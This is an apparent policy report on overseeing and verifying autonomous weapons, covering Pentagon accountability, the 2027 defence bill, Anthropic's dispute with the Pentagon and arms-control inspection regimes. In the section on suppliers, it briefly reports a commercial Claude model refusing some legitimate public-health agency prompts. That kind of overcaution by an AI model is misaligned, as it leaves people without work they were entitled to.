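An inspector general is an investigator inside a department who also reports to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents and is much closer to military operations than GAO. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operational plans, but Congress must then be told. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's.

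Courts can make people testify under oath, but American judges seldom examine attacks in war. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because the law shields the government from claims over combat, and the court extended that protection to the companies. A suit over a death caused by faulty targeting software would probably fail for the same reason. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that would make companies liable. Liability would give them a financial reason to find faults early, but it might also make them less willing to record those faults.

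Reporters cannot compel anyone to give them evidence, but they can interview people the armed force has not. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first said it had stopped a car bomb. Within two weeks the New York Times had used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver was an aid worker who had probably been loading water containers. The Pentagon then admitted the mistake. An Air Force inspector general later blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no breach of the law.

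The Kabul strike happened in a city, where reporters could find camera footage and surviving relatives. A drone that kills a farmer in a jammed area near the front may leave them with neither. Reporters also need to be free to investigate. Since 2022 Russians have risked prison for "discrediting" their armed forces, so a Russian reporter could hardly ask who launched the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

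### What Congress already receives

The Pentagon already reports to Congress on the weapons it has approved and deployed, on waivers, and on changes to Directive 3000.09. These reports mainly cover what has been permitted. A committee could learn from them that the Army had fielded the imaginary munition, but not that the munition had attacked a tractor. The reports also use the directive's definitions, so they leave out targeting software such as Maven and would probably miss a munition that a service had wrongly classed as semi-autonomous.

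Congress has paid more attention to AI recently. The defence law for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, though many of them aimed to speed up its adoption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law also required a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. This could eventually give committees comparable results, but the assessments would cover models before an accident and not what happened during one.

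### The Senate committee's rules of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further. Its text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It wanted conditions attached, which the Arms Control Association summarised:

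- **Human judgement.** People must exercise appropriate levels of judgement, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Weapons must allow supervision, send their controllers adequate data, and include ways to step in, end an attack and take manual control.
- **Records.** Weapons must keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
- **Testing.** The Pentagon's test office, whose proposed budget has fallen by two-thirds, must make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
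- **Incidents.** The Pentagon must keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The conditions on supervision are much more specific than those in Directive 3000.09. A strict reading would rule out using the munition in hunt mode without a radio link, because nobody could intervene after launch. The Pentagon might reply that a timer and a geographic limit are enough to end an attack. Congress should settle this in the text, because the two readings differ when a drone's radio link is jammed.

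The requirement to record "logic" is less clear. For a neural network, "logic" could mean the labels and scores in the table above, or only a general description of how the software works. An investigator could use the scores, the pictures and the exact software to reproduce a decision, but could do very little with a general description.

The incident repository might be the most useful of these measures because it would combine reports from many units. Suppose a fault makes the munition mistake one tractor in 2,000 for a tank, and each of ten brigades encounters 1,000 tractors a month. Each brigade would have only about a 9% chance of seeing the mistake more than once in a month, so a brigade that saw it might think it was a fluke. The ten brigades together would see about five such mistakes a month on average, with a 96% chance of at least two. An analyst reading all the reports would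 probably notice the pattern within a month.

A military incident repository works only if soldiers report near misses, which is hardest when nobody was hurt and the person reporting might face punishment. The United States addressed this problem in aviation in the 1970s by having NASA, which does not discipline pilots, collect their reports and remove their names. Pilots who report promptly also get some protection from penalties for unintentional mistakes. A military repository would need similar arrangements. It should also accept reports from testers and manufacturers, so that a fault seen on a test range is already on file if it appears in combat.

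### The compromise bill of December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee's own draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update to the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The reporting programme was in the draft's cybersecurity section, so it may have been aimed more at hacking and software flaws than at attacks on the wrong people. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the final law.

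The compromise text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The $1.15 trillion bill delivers the defence spending that President Trump had requested but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted, according to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*

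Some provisions on testing survived. Section 212 covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Both subjects respond to complaints from Congress, as the office had lost its senior deputies in the reorganisation and had taken its old reports off its website. Other sections cover autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Section 217 also concerns a repository, but for tests and evaluations rather than accidents in use.

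It is unclear whether the Senate committee's main rules survived. In the parts of the bill on buying and testing weapons, no section title mentions human judgement, target records or an incident repository. Negotiators may have kept the rules elsewhere in the bill, because the House draft put its versions in a separate part on cyberspace. For now, an auditor should treat the rules as proposals and Directive 3000.09 as the standard in force.

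### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

An AI supplier's terms of sale can also limit what an armed force does with the technology. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

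In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. In February he gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

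More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Congress had created the designation in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October Anthropic asked the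 full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The case for and against letting suppliers refuse

The Pentagon's main argument is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. A commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Writing for a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty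 created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The appeals court accepted much of this. Its majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

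Anthropic replied that the armed forces make military decisions but that it knows how its own models fail. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Legality does not settle this objection, because software may be unable to do reliably what is lawful in principle. Judge Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another company. She objected to the penalties, which went far beyond ending a contract.

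The evidence favours Anthropic on the danger of a deliberate shutdown. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after tests that Anthropic does not run. But a model can also fail by refusing a task, without anyone interfering. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the company and its partners then worked to fix the problem. A refusal in combat could lead to deaths, which is a good reason to test for refusals before relying on a model.

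According to the same findings, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the military version's automatic risk scores, and it had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It therefore could not have detected a Pentagon unit breaking its contract, although it could detect the Russian drone developers on its own coding tool. A supplier's refusal is a check at the time of sale, but it is of little help in investigating an attack. The military can also easily get around a refusal by turning to another supplier, and Hegseth said that other companies had never raised such concerns.

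NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum on AI, bars suppliers from disabling systems. The ban protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, and nobody has a strong interest in letting a company switch off a missile defence battery. It would change little for models like the Pentagon's version of Claude, which Anthropic already cannot switch off. It matters more for products that need regular contact with the manufacturer, such as drone software that stops working when a licence expires.

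A supplier that is barred from disabling a weapon can still be allowed to warn about it. If a company discovers that its software mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, its contract should require it to tell the Army the same day, and the Army should decide whether to ground the fleet. The contract should also let the company inform the test office, the inspector general and the defence committees in Congress. Otherwise the Army could ignore the warning without the knowledge of the people who are supposed to check its decisions.

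## What existing inspection regimes cover and what they miss

Almost everyone who has checked the imaginary munition so far works for the government that owns it or sees only what that government discloses. Foreign inspectors have examined other weapons for decades. None of them has a mandate to look for autonomy, but their methods might still detect it. Suppose the munition's owner has promised other states to field it only with confirm mode, in which an operator approves each target, but has secretly kept hunt mode. Inspectors would have to detect hunt mode while following the rules of an existing treaty.

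*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Counting agreements is a crude measure, because a treaty between two states counts as much as one that binds most of the world. Still, several of the strongest regimes have since ended or lost members.

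### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to the research institute SIPRI (2026). By 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

Each year member states declare which plants handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW carries out routine inspections at some of them to check the declarations, as a UK government guide for industry explains. It carried out 200 of these industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

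A cheat would leave the secret plant off the list, so the treaty also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the timetable:

1. The OPCW names the site to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
2. The host has 24 hours after they land to accept the boundary they want or propose another, and 36 hours to get them to the site.
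3. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for up to 72 hours more.
4. The host must let the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they landed.

A host that uses all the time allowed therefore has at least five days between learning the location and admitting inspectors. That is a short time to dismantle a nerve-agent plant and scrub its pipes, but plenty to replace a software file. If one technician with a cable needs five minutes to remove hunt mode from a munition, 120 hours are enough for 1,440 munitions.

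Chemical weapons inspectors watch a site's exits while they wait to enter. They may inspect vehicles that leave, but may not search people or their private cars. This limit matters little when the evidence is a tank of chemicals, but someone could carry software out in a pocket on a memory card. Once inside, inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can lift one corner of a cover to show that there is no reactor underneath, but inspectors cannot rule out hunt mode by looking at a computer that is logged off.

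No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred missions arranged case by case, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere. Fifty-one members had not yet named the airport or border crossing that inspectors should use, which is a basic preparation. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but the right is hard to rely on because no state has used it in almost three decades.

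Syria shows how much even a strong inspection regime can miss. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 its declared programme seemed to be gone. The OPCW later established that Syria had kept using chemical weapons. After the government fell, the new one promised full cooperation, and inspectors may need to visit more than 100 sites. In January 2026 they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders had been moved to a scrapyard a month earlier, although the OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities to keep them in place. In August, however, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

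Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its basic method is bookkeeping. If a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and sends out 80 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

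If plutonium measurements are accurate only to within 2%, a total of 500 kg could be wrong by 10 kg, so plutonium that appears to be missing may never have existed. The IAEA therefore backs up the accounts with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and with cameras, which record what happens between inspectors' visits.

Bookkeeping works for plutonium because any amount removed from one place is missing from it. Copying software leaves the original in place, so bookkeeping would not detect that an engineer had copied hunt mode onto a thousand munitions. Seals would be a little more useful. A seal on a munition's case would show that somebody had opened it, but not that somebody had updated the software by radio.

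The IAEA has also had to deal with undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them wipe surfaces to check for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can survive a thorough cleaning. Deleted software can leave traces too, but a weapon's owner can destroy the memory chip and replace it for a few dollars.

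Nuclear safeguards still operate in most of the world, but they have suffered a serious setback in Iran. SIPRI reports that Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there. The attackers said they wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the attacks left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear material than before.

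### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The two countries inspected each other directly, without an international body. They exchanged large amounts of data about their missiles, bombers and bases, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections of declared sites a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

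On a typical visit to a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile. The hosts opened its nose and put covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They learned how many warheads the missile carried without learning how any of them worked.

The treaty also let the two sides exchange telemetry from up to five launches a year, meaning the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Those data described what a weapon had done, which is much closer to what an inspector of autonomy needs than a count of weapons. But the owner chose which tests to share, and a state could leave hunt mode off during those tests.

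Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reported, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without inspections, American officials could conclude only that Russia "may" have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an official assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no agreed way to check each other's arsenals for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but apparently got no formal answer.

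### Tanks, aircraft and exercises in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members declared what they had at each base, and inspectors arrived at short notice to count it. The regime worked well for years, and members destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under it. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs.

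The Vienna Document is weaker but still in effect. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They exchange information about their forces every year, announce large exercises, and accept area inspections and visits to particular units. According to Wikipedia's article *Vienna Document*, about 90 inspections and 45 visits took place each year between 1992 and 2012. Hosts can keep inspectors away from sensitive points and out of vehicles and aircraft, so an inspector might not get close enough to touch a munition.

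Russia stopped taking part in the Vienna Document in March 2022. It had already blocked the updates due every five years, so the text dates from 2011. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) notes that many other members still carry out visits. These visits are mostly to countries that the visiting states already trust.

The Vienna Document 2011 does not cover military AI. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks states are unlikely to open their AI software to inspection, and proposes measures on hardware and deployments instead. If a state sends AI-guided drones to its border, he argues, the neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about how well the software works. That seems right for a sudden build-up, where an early explanation could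 prevent a panic. But such an explanation would not help anyone who wants to know whether the drones can choose their own targets.

### Rules on arms transfers

Several other instruments cover arms transfers. One, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, requires members to assess the risks of an export and to refuse it if they know the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians. The treaty has no inspectors. SIPRI notes that important suppliers and buyers have not joined, and that many members fail to submit their reports.

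The UN Register of Conventional Arms asks governments to report voluntarily how many major weapons they have imported and exported. Its categories include armed drones, but it is unclear which category, if any, covers the munition. A government that reported a sale would enter a number, a country and perhaps a model name, so an entry for 500 loitering munitions might not show whether they had hunt mode.

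Export controls come closest to covering the software. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed lists under which software specially designed for a weapon needs an export licence, just as the weapon does. A licensing official could approve the munition with confirm mode and refuse to license hunt mode. But the official judges the buyer and the stated use, and seldom tests the product. A later update can reach the buyer over the internet without passing a customs officer. Ordinary components are even harder to stop, as the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone showed.

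### The CCW and civilian AI law

The CCW's existing rules would do very little to verify compliance with a new agreement on autonomous weapons. Members of its mines protocol report each year and must punish people who deliberately kill civilians in breach of it. In 2006 the CCW's members also agreed to consult each other about compliance and to list experts who could help. None of these provisions gives anyone a right to inspect. If states added a protocol on autonomy with the same provisions, the munition's owner could keep hunt mode and report that it was complying, and other states would have to prove a breach without a right to inspect the weapon.

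Recent AI laws do not close this gap. The most detailed, the European Union's AI Act, allows regulators to demand documents and sometimes source code, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers an image-recognition product that a company sells to both farmers and armies. An inspector might learn from the product's civilian paperwork how it was trained and where it fails, but would not have access to the version inside a munition.

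Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exemption and the EU's similar exemption follow from older limits on each body's powers. The Council's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. A government that wanted outside inspection of military AI would have to negotiate it in another forum.

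### The regimes compared

| Instrument | What it examines | Who checks | Right of access | Does it cover weapon software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals, plants and munitions | OPCW inspectors | Routine visits to declared sites; challenge inspections anywhere, never used | No, and a host may log off its computers |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and related sites | IAEA inspectors | Regular access to declared material; wider access under the Additional Protocol | No |
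| New START (expired 2026) | Missiles, bombers and warhead numbers | The other party | Up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites | No, though the parties could share some flight-test data |
| CFE Treaty (defunct) | Five kinds of heavy equipment | Other members | Short-notice inspections | No |
| Vienna Document (without Russia) | Units, equipment and exercises | Other members | A limited number of visits; no right to enter vehicles or aircraft | No |
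| Arms Trade Treaty | Exports and imports | Each government checks itself | None | Not specifically |
| UN Register | Numbers of weapons transferred | Nobody; reports are voluntary | None | No |
| Export controls | Buyers, goods and stated uses | National licensing offices | Whatever the seller's conditions allow | Yes, its transfer, but seldom its behaviour |
| CCW | Reports under some protocols | Nobody | None | No |
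| EU AI Act | Civilian AI | EU and national regulators | Documents and sometimes source code | Not if its purpose is exclusively military |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Public and some private uses of AI | Members report to one another | None | No, because it excludes national defence |

Inspectors have a real right of access only under instruments that do not cover software, and the few that do cover it give nobody access to a weapon. Adding "and autonomous weapons" to an old treaty would not fix this, because the inspection methods depend on features that chemicals, plutonium and tanks have and software lacks. Some of the difficulties predate AI, though, and inspectors have partly worked around them.

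### Identical weapons with different abilities

Inspectors count things they can see. Altmann (2024), a physicist who has studied disarmament since the 1980s, points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a ban on all armed drones would suit inspectors well because they could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. He thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already own armed drones. Under a ban on autonomy alone, permitted and prohibited aircraft would look the same to inspectors.

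The CFE Treaty dealt with a milder form of this problem. Some armoured ambulances and command vehicles looked almost exactly like the troop carriers it limited. The treaty listed these "look-alikes" separately and let inspectors look inside to see whether there was room for an infantry squad. It also let states exclude certain trainer aircraft from their combat aircraft totals after removing the equipment that operated the weapons, and other members could check the result.

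Both solutions relied on a physical difference inside the machine. Kallenborn (2025) suggests something similar for drones in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. He writes that an AI chip does not prove that a drone is autonomous, but the lack of one would be strong evidence that it is not.

Checking for an AI chip would help with a simple drone that a pilot steers by video. It is less useful for a munition whose operator confirms each target, because the munition needs the same chip to recognise tanks whether or not it waits for confirmation. A weapon can also find targets without an AI chip. The Harpy was finding radars by itself long before anyone sold AI chips, because it could locate them from their transmissions.

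### Parts that anyone can buy

Traditional verification monitors the production of things that are hard to make, such as enriched uranium, which requires rare equipment and large buildings. Building a basic autonomous weapon takes a camera, a small computer and some programming. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves.

Chemical inspectors have always dealt with civilian technology. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. The convention bans making or keeping such chemicals for use as weapons, but not the chemicals themselves. It lists the riskiest ones and requires companies to declare plants that handle more than certain quantities. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 were at plants that make no listed chemical in declarable amounts but might be able to switch to doing so.

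Monitoring chemical precursors requires a threshold below which inspectors can ignore small users, since a few grams will not supply an army. A laptop and one skilled engineer may be enough to write software that lets a drone hunt for targets, and that software can be copied for free. A threshold for autonomous weapons would therefore have to apply to something else, such as factories that make thousands of armed drones a month. Those factories are easier to find, but inspectors would still have to work out what the drones could do.

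The Biological Weapons Convention, a discouraging precedent for AI weapons, has 190 members and no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposal, arguing in part that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Wan and colleagues think military AI is heading toward a similar arrangement of signed promises and voluntary reports. Software resembles biology more than chemistry because a small team can do the work in an ordinary building and the forbidden product can multiply.

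### Changes after the inspectors leave

Even a perfect inspection shows only the state of a weapon on the day it is inspected. Altmann writes that a force could pass an inspection of its control software and soon afterwards upload a version that allows autonomous attack. He concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will be unable to attack by itself.

New START had to deal with weapons that could change roles. The United States wanted to keep about 40 of its B-52 bombers for conventional bombs without having them count as nuclear. Technicians removed the switch and wiring that the crew needed to arm nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could inspect the bombers. Russia complained for years that it could not be sure the change was permanent.

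The complaint was partly valid, because mechanics could have put the parts back. But they would have needed the parts, trained people and hangar time for each bomber, and the other side might have noticed. The work made cheating slow, which is often all that verification can do. Restoring hunt mode to the munition requires none of this work. A ban that relied on inspection would have to slow the change deliberately, for instance by making hunt mode depend on a separate component, so that inspectors could see whether it was missing. Armies that want to fix faults quickly would dislike anything that made their weapons harder to reprogram.

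### Attacks in wartime

Most inspectors visit factories, storage sites and bases. A weapon's autonomy may be visible only during an attack, because a unit can keep autonomous targeting switched off until then. Governments are also least willing to admit foreign inspectors during a war.

Among existing inspection bodies, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the best record of investigating the use of weapons. In January 2026 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. For other Syrian cases, it has asked the authorities for military logs and flight records. Someone investigating an attack by an autonomous weapon would want much the same documents.

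The report came more than nine years after the attack, and investigators could enter Syria and see official papers only because the government had changed. The OPCW can name culprits in Syria because its members voted in 2018 to let it. Its powers are narrower elsewhere. It has confirmed that samples from Ukrainian battlefields contained a riot-control agent, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare, but it has no standing mandate to say who used it. It cannot act on the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan until a member state makes a well-supported request.

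A new body could start with wider powers, and an inquiry nine years late is better than none if commanders know that one may come. But inspectors would still have less evidence than they do for chemical weapons. Poisonous chemicals and their breakdown products can remain in soil, clothing or blood, whereas a crater looks the same whether the weapon chose the target itself or a person confirmed it. Altmann proposes that armed forces record each attack and seal the record at the time, so that inspectors can check it once the fighting has moved on.

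### When the evidence is also the secret

Armed forces have good reasons to keep their software secret. If an enemy learned that a munition mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, it could use tractors as decoys. Miotto adds that states do not want to reveal the limits of their AI to their rivals.

Earlier inspectors worked around secrecy by asking narrower questions, which the inspected party could answer without revealing what it wanted to keep secret. Under New START, covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. Under managed access, a chemical plant can protect its recipe by insisting that inspectors test a sample only for the presence of listed chemicals. It can also let inspectors choose some of its buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

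That separation is much harder with the munition. The code and data that let it recognise a tank are the best evidence that it could search for targets on its own, and they are also what an enemy would most like to study. An inspection might not have to reveal them, because the inspector mainly needs to know whether the munition can attack before a person approves. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes limiting software inspections to the parts that control functions such as the use of force. Engineers would have to build the munition so that those parts were separate, and most weapons in service were not designed for foreign inspection.

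## How an independent inspection could be carried out

Suppose several states agree that no loitering munition may attack until a person has approved its target. They set up an inspectorate, and one member declares that it has 500 of the imaginary munitions and that all of them have only confirm mode. In fact, some still have hunt mode. Nobody has carried out an inspection of this kind, but researchers have proposed ways of doing most of it.

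No procedure would make the inspectors certain. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" extent today, and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on data centres to become verifiable in that time, but weapons are harder to check because they move around and armed forces guard their secrets.

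Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 CSET paper uses the standard set by the American official Paul Nitze, who wanted inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. One munition with hunt mode, which lets it choose its own targets, would hardly affect a war, but if 5% of an army's 100,000 munitions had it, the army could launch 5,000 such weapons.

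### Writing a rule that inspectors can check

States first have to agree on what they are banning. For the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from every regional group at the UN. They found governments still divided over the definition of an autonomous weapon after more than a decade of talks. They advise any government that wants an agreement to build on the draft text the CCW's expert group has been developing.

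A definition that satisfies diplomats may still be little use to an inspector. The rule could take one of three forms:

- a limit on things that inspectors can see, such as how many munitions a state has or where it keeps them;
- a ban on an ability, so that the munition must be unable to attack without approval;
- a duty about use, so that a person must approve every attack and the state must keep evidence of it.

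The ban on an ability, which sounds the strictest, requires inspectors to prove that the ability is missing from a large body of secret software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called this "virtually impossible". They would still ban the ability but rely mainly on checking how states use their weapons.

Gubrud and Altmann also want the rule to define approval. Under Directive 3000.09 an operator "selects" a target, which could mean moving a cursor onto one vehicle or just saying "go" when the weapon has found a group. They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any doubt about which one the operator means, and another to start the attack. Each action leaves a log entry that an inspector can look for.

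Exceptions need the same care, because a state could describe almost any weapon as defensive. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt only supervised weapons that intercept projectiles that arrive too fast for a person to handle, and would never let these weapons attack people. The munition would not qualify, because it is built to search for tanks for 40 minutes.

The inspection should also have a narrow aim. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit some uses if the rules were clear and each state could check the others. Finally, the states should agree which parts of a weapon they will open to inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists code, training data, logs and model weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. Logs are probably the easiest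 to share, because an old log reveals much less than the weights about how to fool the weapon.

### Declarations and the first visit

Each member then declares its factories and control stations, and the serial number, software version and storage site of every munition. Altmann would add photographs and the size of each type. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous military system and the state of its AI model, and tying the weapons review to that registered state. Retraining the network would require a new entry. The proposal does not cover lethal weapons, which are left to a later paper, but a similar register would suit them.

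An enemy could use a full list of storage sites to choose targets. A state could therefore withhold each site's entry and give the inspectorate only its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. When inspectors chose a site, the state would reveal that entry, and the inspectors could use the fingerprint to check that the state had not changed it after learning of the visit.

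The simplest way to cheat is to leave munitions off the declared list, so inspectors should compare the list with what the factory bought. If a factory bought 800 cameras, declares 500 munitions with one camera each and has 40 cameras in store, 260 cameras are unexplained. They may have gone into another product, but then the factory should have invoices. Wreckage with an undeclared serial number would be much stronger evidence. Gubrud and Altmann also want each member's laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. This could help because people have to build and guard a secret stockpile, and any of them could report it.

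On the first visit, inspectors count and tag the munitions, examine some of them closely and record the fingerprint of the approved software. CSET explains that a state might accept this because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into code. One common method reduces the whole Book of Genesis to 64 characters. On later visits, inspectors read a munition's memory with their own equipment, calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the recorded one.

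A match shows only that the software has not changed since the first visit. If hunt mode was already hidden in it, later matches would not reveal it. The first examination therefore has to be the most thorough.

A state that legitimately retrains its recognition network every month would produce 12 new software fingerprints a year, and each would look like a possible violation. To avoid this, the inspectorate could take separate fingerprints of the firing controls and the recognition network, then re-examine the software only when the firing controls change.

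### Choosing which munitions to examine

Inspectors seldom have time to open all 500 munitions. Suppose 25 of them have hunt mode. The first one they pick at random has a 475 in 500 chance of being clean. If it is clean, the next has a 474 in 499 chance, and so on. Multiplying the first 56 of these fractions gives the chance that all 56 munitions are clean, which is just under 5%. Examining 56 munitions therefore gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

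| Munitions with hunt mode, out of 500 | Number to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 |
| 25 | 56 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 1 | 475 |

The number of munitions inspectors need to examine depends much more on the share that break the rule than on the size of the stockpile. If 5% of 50,000 munitions had hunt mode, examining 59 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Rarer violations require larger samples, so members should decide in advance how many they could tolerate missing.

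A state can defeat a good sample if it has time to alter the chosen munitions before they are inspected. Only about three of the 56 chosen munitions would have hunt mode. If removing it takes five minutes per munition, a technician who knows which three have it needs only 15 minutes. Inspectors should therefore seal the chosen munitions in containers that block radio signals as soon as the numbers are drawn. The two sides could draw the numbers by rolling dice together, so that neither controls the choice.

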